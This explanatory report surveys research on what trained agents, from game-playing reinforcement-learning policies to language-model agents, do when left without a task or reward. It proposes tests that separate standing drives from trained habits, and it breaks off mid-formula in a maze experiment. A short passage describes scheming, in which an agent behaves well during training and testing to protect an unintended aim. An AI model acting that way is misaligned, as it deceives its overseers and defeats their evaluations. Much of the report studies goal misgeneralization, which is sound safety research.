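# What trained agents do when no task or reward is given

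## What does it mean for an agent to have no task?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a controller that steers a simulated car or a language model that opens files and runs commands on a computer. Developers nearly always build agents for some purpose and judge them by how well they serve it. A small line of research instead places trained agents in task-absent settings, which have no assignment, success condition or score. Researchers leave the agent running and record what it does. Some want to know whether training has left the agent with a goal of its own. Others only want a record of its habits, since agents in ordinary use also run out of work or receive instructions too vague to determine what the agent should do.

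The results are easy to misread without some mechanics, above all a clear picture of where reward enters and where it doesn't.

### Policy, reward and deployment

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes this as π: H → Δ(A), where H is the set of possible observation histories, A is the set of available actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. Given a history, the policy assigns a probability to each action, and the program then draws one according to those probabilities. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and its parameters, often millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities.

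Reinforcement learning is a way of setting those numbers, the agent's parameters. Sam Ringer describes the process in the essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). The agent plays through a batch of episodes, each a single run from start to finish. A reward function, which is a separate part of the training program, scores what happened. Gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps, making actions that scored well more probable and actions that scored badly less so. The training program uses the reward to make these changes, outside the agent. Ringer compares this to breeding dogs over many generations until they sit on command, without ever giving any of them a biscuit.

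Deployment is the use of the agent after training. Normally, the parameters stay fixed and the scoring code is no longer used. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020) describes a method that keeps adjusting the policy during deployment. Because the reward is no longer available, the method needs a different training signal.

For most deployed policies, removing the reward changes nothing they can observe. An agent trained on a video game, for example, receives the screen as input. If the scoring code is deleted, the screen looks the same unless it displays the score, so the agent's action probabilities stay the same too. Agents in use usually have no reward, so reporting that an agent had none doesn't distinguish an experiment from ordinary use. The experiments change the observation, by removing an object or leaving the prompt blank.

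By contrast, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only input is the recent history of rewards and the agent's own actions. Switching off the reward would remove such an agent's only source of information about its environment. In the simplest environment they tested, the reward rises as a point nears its target, so the policy can locate itself by moving and checking whether the reward increases. There it reached 95% of the performance of a policy that received the state directly, compared with 66% at balancing a pole and 70% at racing a car.

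A less extreme exception is the agent that learns to use reward as an input during an episode. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a network the new state, its last action, the last reward and a flag for the end of an episode. The network's memory carried over between episodes in the same world, so it could adapt to an unfamiliar world without changing its parameters. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a line from this design to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. For these agents, a missing reward is information. In one of Duan and colleagues' mazes, the agent lost 0.04 points at every time step, so it never received a steady stream of zeros in training. Its response to one might show only how it handles unfamiliar input.

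### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a policy too. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) treats text generation in these terms. Developers first train the model to predict text, then post-train it with example replies and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. The assistant still answers only when something calls it. Developers make it an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that supplies instructions, tools and memory and calls the model repeatedly. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), most language agents combine an instruction-tuned model with a scaffold made of prompts, though some designs add further training.

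Writing scores into the prompt does, in a sense, put reward back into the model's input, and *Reward Is Enough* argues that language models can learn from rewards in this way. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found only a slight effect in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They gave six models the same past attempts at coding problems and changed only the reward attached to each attempt. Only 14 of the 360 problem-model pairs showed an improvement that depended on the rewards being true. The prompts listed raw attempts and scores, and a more elaborate memory might work better. Still, deleting a score from a prompt may well change an agent's behaviour less than deleting a sentence would.

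The scaffold's loop matters more, because once an assistant ends its turn, the model computes nothing until the scaffold calls it again. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of coding assistants on a simulated island, therefore uses "agent" to mean the whole deployed system. The study's scaffold opens each session with "Begin" and sends a continuation prompt, an automatic message to carry on, whenever the assistant stops. One agent replied to several of these messages in a row with only a full stop, which is about as close to doing nothing as the setup allows.

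The same constraint applies to game-playing policies. The network in *RL²* ends in a function that converts its internal scores into probabilities adding up to one, so it always produces some action. Standing still, if available, is another action with its own probability. An untrained network with random parameters would also move about an empty room, so activity alone doesn't show that an agent has goals.

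In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act without a task. They took states from the middle of real runs in three text environments, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and explicitly allowed the model to ask what it should do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld (household chores), 36.7% in ScienceWorld (school science) and 94.6% in WebShop (online shopping). In ALFWorld, a half-finished chore served as a substitute for the instruction. The model acted 99.7% of the time in states that suggested an obvious next step, such as standing at a shelf with an object in hand, but only 28.9% of the time when the next step was open.

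### Five ways of taking the task away

Experimenters remove the task by deleting the goal object, leaving the prompt empty, permitting the agent to do anything, letting it keep running after it has finished, or having it interact only with other agents. All five methods leave something in place that can work as an instruction.

Games offer the clearest case of a missing goal object. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Ringer describes how the agent kept running to the right when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere. Training had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, because going right always led to the coin. Deleting the coin would still leave the layout the agent had always run across, which is enough to make it run right.

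The simplest way to remove a language model's task is to give it a prompt that contains no request. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 samples from 16 models using minimal, topic-neutral inputs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about programming (27.1% of outputs) and mathematics (24.6%), while Meta's Llama models most often produced literary text (9.1%). However, a text predictor will still continue a neutral prompt as some kind of document. In a chat model, the formatting around even an empty message marks where a reply belongs.

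A prompt that says an agent has no task can still give it one. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each under a system prompt with the words "You have no external task and can do what you want." In all 18 runs, the agents took up projects, self-experiments or philosophy. But the same prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and adds that it must proactively choose what to explore, which is effectively an assignment. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, used much barer wording, such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task.", in folders of simulated public-service records. There 80.3% of the open-ended runs were idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and continued until it hit the turn or time limit, and in 32.4% the agent's written reasoning included a statement that it needed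 an instruction. Idle agents spent most of their turns reading files, often the same ones again. The two studies also used different models and tools, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the prompts alone, but the prompts are a likely cause.

The default prompt in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world with many language-model agents, is even more suggestive. It describes the agent as having "no set goal" but then lists several: explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight. An agent that then competes has chosen one of the listed goals. A separate condition in the same work omits the motivational text.

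After an agent finishes a task, the request remains in its context. Kozachek and Srivastava also asked their agents for a short summary of the files in a directory. DeepSeek-V3 completed the job in three turns, while Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the summary for all fifty available turns. Llama probably kept answering because the scaffold kept calling it with the request still in context, rather than because it was committed to writing summaries.

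Finally, researchers can leave models alone with each other, so that each model's messages serve as prompts for the other. Anthropic, Claude's developer, connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and described the results in the model's system card. The science magazine Nautilus quotes "You have complete freedom" as one of the opening prompts. The system card describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a theme or pattern to which long unguided runs repeatedly converge. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models from other developers reach this state within the first half of a dialogue and stay there. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* likens the arrangement to asking an AI to re-create its own picture over and over, so that tiny biases accumulate and a very slight initial leaning could lead to an extreme ending.

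### Habits, goals and drives

This report uses three terms to distinguish the possible findings. The first, default behaviour, is what a trained agent tends to do when nothing in the situation calls for anything else. In one of Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, for example, Mistral-Small-2603 was told to do what it wanted and repeated the same actions for fifty turns. On the last turn, it re-read the introductory file it had opened on the first.

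A self-assigned goal is an aim that the agent states or visibly pursues though nobody set it. In one of Szeider's runs, OpenAI's o3 model resolved to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and then invented a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, with pseudocode and a plan for testing it. Nobody had asked for the algorithm, but the general aim echoed the system prompt, which contains the phrase "continuous exploration" and mentions a database of memories. Researchers therefore need to compare each self-assigned goal with the wording of the agent's prompt to see how much of the goal the agent supplied.

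A standing drive is a disposition to bring about some kind of outcome. The disposition persists across situations and does not need a prompt to start or sustain it. The ant project would be evidence of a drive only if the agent pursued the same sort of aim again with different wording and different tools, and without a loop that restarted it after every reply. Proper tests need controls of this kind. An agent can set itself goals without having a standing drive. Cloos and colleagues describe the goals of their island agents as "held lightly".

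The distinction matters because researchers disagree about what training produces. Some expect training on many different long tasks to favour what those tasks share, a general capacity to hold an aim and pursue it past obstacles. Such an agent might end up with an aim its developers never intended and could then scheme, meaning behave well during training and testing to protect that aim. Ringer regards this as possible but not a given, since a model becomes goal-directed only if training happens to select for it. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), expects something closer to habit. In his view, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and the agent does not come to seek reward as its main aim. He allows that training on a broad range of tasks might change this, because every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, while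 each task's own routines are reinforced only by that task. If the habit view is right, a change of surroundings should disrupt most of what agents do when left alone, whereas a drive would persist and also appear in settings where nobody had thought to test for it.

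## How could a standing drive be told from a habit left by training?

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that a person's action may come from a goal, a habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone. The same problem arises when an agent is busy with a project nobody assigned. To test for a standing drive, an experimenter therefore has to change something in the agent's situation and see whether the activity continues. How informative a change is depends on what else could have produced the activity.

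### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the activity is a likely continuation of the context. A document that begins by describing a free, autonomous machine will often go on to show the machine exploring or reflecting, and a text predictor may continue the prompt in the same way. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this extrapolation from training text and propose measuring it by showing the prompt to language models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored as anxious after reading accounts of traumatic events, and less so after a relaxation text. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4's scores could reflect either an anxiety-like state or a continuation of the story. The same test would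 be easy to run on any "do what you want" experiment. A correct forecast wouldn't rule out a drive, though, since a model that had one might act in the same way.

More specifically, the model may be playing a persona. Szeider's system prompt calls the agent autonomous and tells it that all activity must originate from it, so a model that plays this part well will be active. An experimenter can check this by telling a copy of the model to play the character without the rest of the setup and seeing whether it behaves the same way. Personas can also come from training. Schulz and Scheuber cite a reasoning model that developers had rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Afterwards, its written reasoning more often mentioned DAN, a character from attempts to make models drop their safety rules. If training strengthens a character until it pursues the same kind of outcome under any prompt, that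 character fits the definition of a standing drive.

The activity could also be a habit of completing tasks. Post-training gives a model many jobs involving files, tools and error messages, and these cues may come to trigger the routine by themselves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a text-based grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The system prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may partly account for these moves.

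The remaining explanation is a standing drive. The table gives rough predictions for six changes an experimenter could make.

| Change | Likely continuation | Requested persona | Cue-triggered habit | Standing drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stop, and nothing restarts it | Stops where such a text would end | Continues if the character would | Stops once the visible jobs run out | Continues |
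| New instructions, or none | Follows the new wording | Ends with the character | Stays while the files and tools stay | Seeks the same kind of outcome |
| The usual means fail | Does whatever usually follows a failure in text | Responds in character | Repeats the failed action or stops | Tries another route to the same end |
| The activity has a price | Depends on how the text presents the price | Depends on the character | Changes little | Pays at first, gives up when the price is high |
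| The agent restarts without notes | Starts on whatever the new context suggests | Returns only if the prompt does | Returns if the cues do | Returns even in new surroundings |
| The outcome becomes worthless | Depends on the announcement's wording | Depends on the character | Continues | Stops |

The continuation and persona columns are vague because a language model can imitate almost anything given suitable text. Experimenters can reduce this problem by collecting the outside models' forecasts before the run. Several of these causes may also act on an agent at once, in which case a test may only change their relative influence.

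### Five changes and their confounds

A stopping test needs a different scaffold from Szeider's, which ran the agent again as soon as it finished a response and used its last output as the next input. The scaffold should include a command that ends the session, state that ending carries no penalty, and send no continuation prompt if the agent falls silent. An agent with a drive should then keep working within its turn. But post-training also teaches assistants to end their turn after replying, and that habit could hide a drive. An agent might also use the exit command just because its description is appealing. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave models a tool that did nothing for their task. Grok 4 spent 32.2% of its calls on the tool when it was described as a way to reset the model's processing state, and 10% when it was described as a status check.

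An experimenter can reword or remove the instructions to see how much of the activity comes from them. Even the barest prompt can work as an instruction, so the experimenter needs to try many versions, including some that favour inactivity, and look for behaviour that stays constant. That behaviour may still be a habit left by training. In Szeider's 2025 runs, given the same prompt, GPT-5 and o3 always built projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. The prompt can't explain that difference, but different trained habits would explain it as well as different drives would.

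Blocking an agent's usual means to an end tests whether it is pursuing that end. Szeider's o3 agent, the one that invented an ant-inspired algorithm, wrote a Python simulation to test its idea in an environment that couldn't run code. It then traced the program's execution in writing and listed four bugs. That looks like a second route to the same end, although debugging also commonly follows a program listing. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability rather than the absence of a goal. Success can mislead too, because developers train coding agents to work around errors, and an error message may trigger that routine. A silent block would remove that cue, because the tool would appear to work without producing the outcome, and only an agent that checked for the outcome would notice.

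Psychologists measure motivation by increasing the effort needed to get a reward. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea by asking models to estimate a block's height from noisy readings. Each further reading improves the estimate less, so the number a model takes measures its persistence. They acknowledge that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, in which case the measure doesn't separate deliberate behaviour from habit. Without a task, the agent also has no score to lose by persisting, so the activity would have to use up something the agent could use elsewhere, such as tool calls. If the agent persisted even when the activity used up a lot of that resource, it could have either a strong drive or a habit that doesn't respond to resource use. It would be more informative if the agent did less of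 the activity as the amount required rose, and more again when it fell.

Finally, the experimenter can interrupt the agent and restart it. Schulz and Scheuber explain that a fresh start removes whatever was in the context but keeps what is stored in the model's parameters. The experimenter must also delete the agent's notes, since the model would read them back into its context. Szeider's agents kept both a database of memories and their full message history, so the continuity of their projects is not evidence for or against a drive. If a project resumed without either, the old context could not be the cause, but a habit is also stored in the parameters and would return with the same files and tools. The experimenter should therefore restart the agent with different files and tools. The experimenter also needs a baseline, because copies of a model often produce the same ideas. If fresh copies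 that never began the project take it up in half their runs, an interrupted agent that does so has not necessarily resumed its earlier work.

### Making the outcome worthless

The sixth change, outcome devaluation, comes from animal learning research. In the early 1980s, Adams and Dickinson studied whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food or because the lever has come to trigger the press. *Investigating habits* describes one of Adams's experiments. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward, and Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they developed an aversion to it. When they could press the lever again, no reward came. Otherwise, an animal might have stopped only because it had just learned that pressing now produced unpleasant food. Animals with moderate training pressed less, so some knowledge of the outcome had been guiding them.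 *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that after much longer training, animals kept pressing despite the aversion.

This result gives a clear definition of habit, but it is hard to obtain. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues report five experiments, all of which failed to produce habits in people through long repetition. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action looks like a habit if the procedure doesn't make the outcome worthless. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that the outcome has lost its value.

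Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of this test for machines. An experimenter trains two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and the other at length. In a separate phase, the experimenter sets the reward for one outcome to zero, or tells the copies that the outcome is now worthless, and then tests them without feedback. If only the copy with long training keeps acting to get that outcome, that points to excess habit. If both do so to a similar degree and have learned little about which action earns which outcome, the fault lies in goal-directed control.

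Most deployed agents never observe a reward, so when they have no task, an experimenter can only tell them that an outcome has lost its value. Suppose an agent left alone fills a folder with summaries of documents, and the experimenter tells it that the folder will be erased at the end of the session. If the agent continues, the writing may be a habit. If it stops, it may have been working towards stored summaries, or it may have read the announcement as a polite instruction to stop.

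An older design with two rewards could help separate these readings. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eats its fill of one of them. An animal guided by outcomes should afterwards favour the action that earns the other food. Researchers could likewise give the agent two folders, only one of which will be erased. If it abandoned that folder and kept working on the other, it would be responding to the outcome and not to general discouragement. To mimic eating to fullness, they could give the agent a complete set of summaries and see whether it writes more.

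The experimenter still has to guess which outcome to make worthless, and an agent that keeps writing once the folder is erased may have been pursuing a different one, such as learning from the documents. Sensitivity to outcomes also doesn't show that a drive is standing, since an agent that someone had asked for summaries should stop too on learning that they were useless. Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone narrows down the answer very little, because a simple task can be solved in many ways. Their strongest test is to silence the internal pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If a habit was sustaining the behaviour, sensitivity to the outcome should return. The test requires an agent in which researchers can tell this pathway apart from the one that responds to outcomes.

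### What a run of activity is worth as evidence

These tests differ greatly in how much a result can show. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a result under one explanation by its probability under another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent with a drive would be active in 95% of ordinary runs and an agent with a prompted habit in 90%. One active run favours the drive by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Thirteen active runs, if each counts as separate evidence, favour it by (0.95/0.90)¹³, which is only about 2 to 1.

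Suppose the experimenter lets the agent stop without penalty, and that an agent with a drive would continue 80% of the time and an agent with a habit 5% of the time. If the agent continues, the result favours a drive by 16 to 1. If it stops, the result favours a habit by nearly 5 to 1 (95% against 20%). Someone who started with odds of 20 to 1 against a drive would still put them at about 10 to 1 against after the thirteen active runs. One continuation in the stopping test, without those runs, would bring the odds to 5 to 4 against.

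Even the 2 to 1 ratio overstates the evidence, because thirteen runs of one model all use the same parameters and so aren't independent evidence about how training shaped them. In the extreme case, every model is either always active or never active, and training produces an always-active model 95% of the time if it instils a drive and 90% of the time if it instils a habit. The first run then shows which kind of model it is, the other twelve add nothing, and the ratio stays at 1.06. Similarly, ten repetitions of the stopping test with one model don't justify multiplying together ten factors of 16.

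Repeated runs of one model show how reliably that model behaves in a certain way, but learning what a kind of training produces requires separately trained models. In an earlier preprint, Schulz and Scheuber trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which is much stronger evidence about the effect of the training than sixteen runs of a single pair would be.

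### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict its behaviour.

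The calculation starts from a candidate utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. It then builds a family of imaginary agents that pursue U with different levels of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. A parameter β sets the competence. At β = 0 the imaginary agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. MEG picks the member of the family that best predicts the real agent and measures its advantage over a guess that gives every action the same probability. When the agent can observe the full state of its environment, the formula is:

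MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here π is the real agent's policy and π_β is the imaginary agent's. The action and state at step t are a_t and s_t, |A| is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over what the real agent does.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a tiny grid. Cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees which side it is on and takes one step. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time, which corresponds to β = log 2. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A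 mouse that always reaches the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG, because β can be negative and avoiding the cheese is just as predictable.

Nobody knows the utility function of an agent that has no task. MEG can still be applied by searching a set of utility functions and keeping the highest score, but the choice of set largely determines the result. For example, a mouse that always steps left has a MEG of 0 for cheese, because the cheese is on the left only half the time. If the set also includes a preference for being on the left, the same mouse scores the maximum of 0.69. Any agent that always takes the same action in the same state is perfectly optimal under a utility function that gives 1 point for each action it takes and 0 for every alternative. Because such a function only redescribes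 the agent's behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. They suggest excluding utility functions that depend on the agent's own actions, or penalising complicated ones. The exclusion doesn't help with the left-stepping mouse, because its preference concerns where it ends up.

They also tested MEG in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward fell, because there were more ways for an agent to reach the target without aiming for it. Vague goals attributed to agents left alone have the same weakness. Almost any activity would satisfy an aim like "learn something", so such activity is poor evidence that the agent has that aim. A prediction that the agent will bring a certain file into a certain state is harder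 to satisfy by accident, particularly if the experimenter writes it down beforehand and then changes the agent's surroundings.

Everitt and colleagues measure something different, namely how much of its ability a model applies to a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements it can repeat. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only job, then simulate how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model could average 18 cm by fully using its ability, and its towers actually average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random towers. Most of the models they tested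 in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the job. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped somewhat.

This formula needs a score, so when no task is given, it can't be calculated until somebody chooses a score. A model might reach 1 on every assigned task and still do nothing when left alone, while a model with a drive of its own could score poorly because it was working on something else.

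### Stated reasons as evidence

Agents often explain what they are doing, and asking them takes far less work than running these experiments. Their answers have some value because they can help the experimenter choose which outcome to try making worthless, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Szeider's two papers also cite evidence of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that models have some grasp of what they know, and Binder and colleagues found that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on data about that behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber add that models do this poorly unless trained for it.

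An agent's stated reason for an action can arise after the fact. In one run from Szeider's 2025 study, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it first read the description of itself that it had saved in memory, then explained that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to consult its identity before acting. The explanation fits the action but had played no part in the prediction, and agents with a memory tool ordinarily check their saved notes at the start of a session.

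Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about their own state change when nothing relevant has changed. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. At each tool call, the model rated its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs offered a tool for resetting the model's "processing state", which only returned a message that the system was back at baseline. Ratings still fell by 1.17 points on average between a call to this tool and the next tool call.

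The models chose when to use the tool, so they might have used it when their ratings had peaked and were about to fall anyway. To test this, Szeider gave other runs a neutral status-check tool. Using it lowered ratings less, from not at all for Opus to 0.57 points for Grok. Most of the effect came from the original tool's description, since pairing that description with a neutral reply still lowered ratings by 1.29 points. Telling the models to ignore such language didn't remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Given that instruction, Opus never used the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

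Szeider allows two readings. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, or the description may have altered some internal state that they then reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. We can't tell from the experiment which is right, but on both readings the rating is useless as evidence of how the task is going. The result bears less directly on agents without a task, since the setup required these ratings and they concerned strain, not reasons for acting. Still, if a few words about relief can lower reported strain, a system prompt about exploration could plausibly produce reports of curiosity.

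In the 2025 study, Szeider asked models to rate their own experience on a ten-point scale, sometimes after giving them the history of another model's run. Grok 4 rated itself 1.0 on average when the history was its own and 9.3 when it came from Claude Sonnet 4. The rating depended heavily on the transcript, even though the question was about the model.

The reasons an agent gives for its behavior are most useful as predictions to test. If it says it writes summaries to help the next reader, the experimenter can tell it there will be no next reader. If it keeps writing them and gives a new reason, the first one probably wasn't what kept it writing.

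## What do agents in games and mazes do when the goal or reward is removed?

Games allow clean tests because the experimenter knows exactly what earned reward in training and can change one object at a time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in several small video games and then altered the levels. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one of the resulting maze agents. In most of these tests, the researchers moved the target or changed what was around it. Mini and colleagues also removed the target entirely, but mainly as a step in measuring something else.

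| Game | In training | At test | Change to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Moved |
| Maze, cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Moved |
| Maze, yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Replaced by two partial matches |
| Keys and chests | Two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest | Kept, but scarcer than the keys |
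| Maze, cheese near the corner | Cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares | Cheese anywhere, or no cheese | Moved in some tests, removed in others |

### Running past the coin

The CoinRun agent has no memory and sees only the current image of the game. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. Its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agent generally ran past it to that end.

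An agent that runs through a whole level will hit many coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have influenced the agent a little.

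One agent in *CoinRun* reached the end of the level and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin behind it. The agent had never faced this situation in training, where a coin at the wall had always ended the level. The jumping is probably what the network outputs for an unfamiliar image, and is weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing.

The coin had always stood next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than following a rule to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back.

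The same training also produced a critic, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training program uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin, and found no discernible difference. This comparison does test what happens when the coin is removed, but only for the critic's estimates, not the agent's behaviour. The results also mean that the critic and the output that chooses the agent's actions had come to depend on different features of the level, neither of them the coin, even though the two outputs share most of the network.

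Small changes to the training levels changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often at test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. The preference for running right therefore came from one particular set of levels, and an experimenter who knew only that the agent had trained "to collect coins" could not have predicted it.

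### Keys that open nothing

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. The test mazes had the opposite ratio, so half the keys were useless.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the game with exact numbers of keys and chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves collects them somewhat too early, but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it can't use. Reinforcement learning on the first kind of maze does little to favor an agent that values opening chests over one that values keys for themselves.

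Langosco and colleagues found that their agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. The game displays collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures, leaving chests unopened. This behavior fits a habit triggered by the sight of a key better than an aim of possessing keys, since the agent already had the keys shown there.

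A language model can show a milder version of this. In a test by Arghal and colleagues, published in February 2026, there was a key but no door, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went for the useless key. It still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were optimal. Most of its other moves went towards the key, but there were few of them, and some would have gone that way by chance.

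Their second test gives better evidence. The grid had two equally short routes to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them, so picking it up required no detour. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of roughly 100 runs. If it would have split evenly between the routes without the key, chance would rarely produce this result. Arghal and colleagues also note that the agent succeeded less often with the key present, in 71.4% of runs against 75.5% in matching grids without one. With samples of this size, that gap could easily be chance.

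Arghal and colleagues also rotated, mirrored and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, so it evidently wasn't following a directional rule like the CoinRun agent's. Arghal and colleagues had removed the door, and with it the reason to want a key, but throughout these tests the goal square remained in the grid and the prompt asked the agent to reach it. The result therefore concerns how a familiar object can divert an agent that has a task.

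### A maze with no cheese

In the first maze game of Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, up to 16 squares wide. The agents relied less on location as the region grew, but still used it until the region was quite large.

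Mini and colleagues tested the agent trained with cheese in the 5 × 5 region on 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Agents trained with cheese in the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right area, so modestly widening the region was enough to make the agent tend to seek cheese as well as the corner.

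Whether the agent reached the cheese depended largely on distance. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would do so in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%. The number of steps to the cheese mattered, as it would for any efficient agent. The straight-line distance also seemed to matter, although it is irrelevant to an optimal route because the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues are less confident of this effect. If it is real, seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it even when the walk there is long.

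To find out where the agent goes with no cheese at all, they deleted it from 100 mazes and calculated how readily the policy would walk straight to each square. Their measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path:

P(s_t) = ( π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}) )^(1/t)

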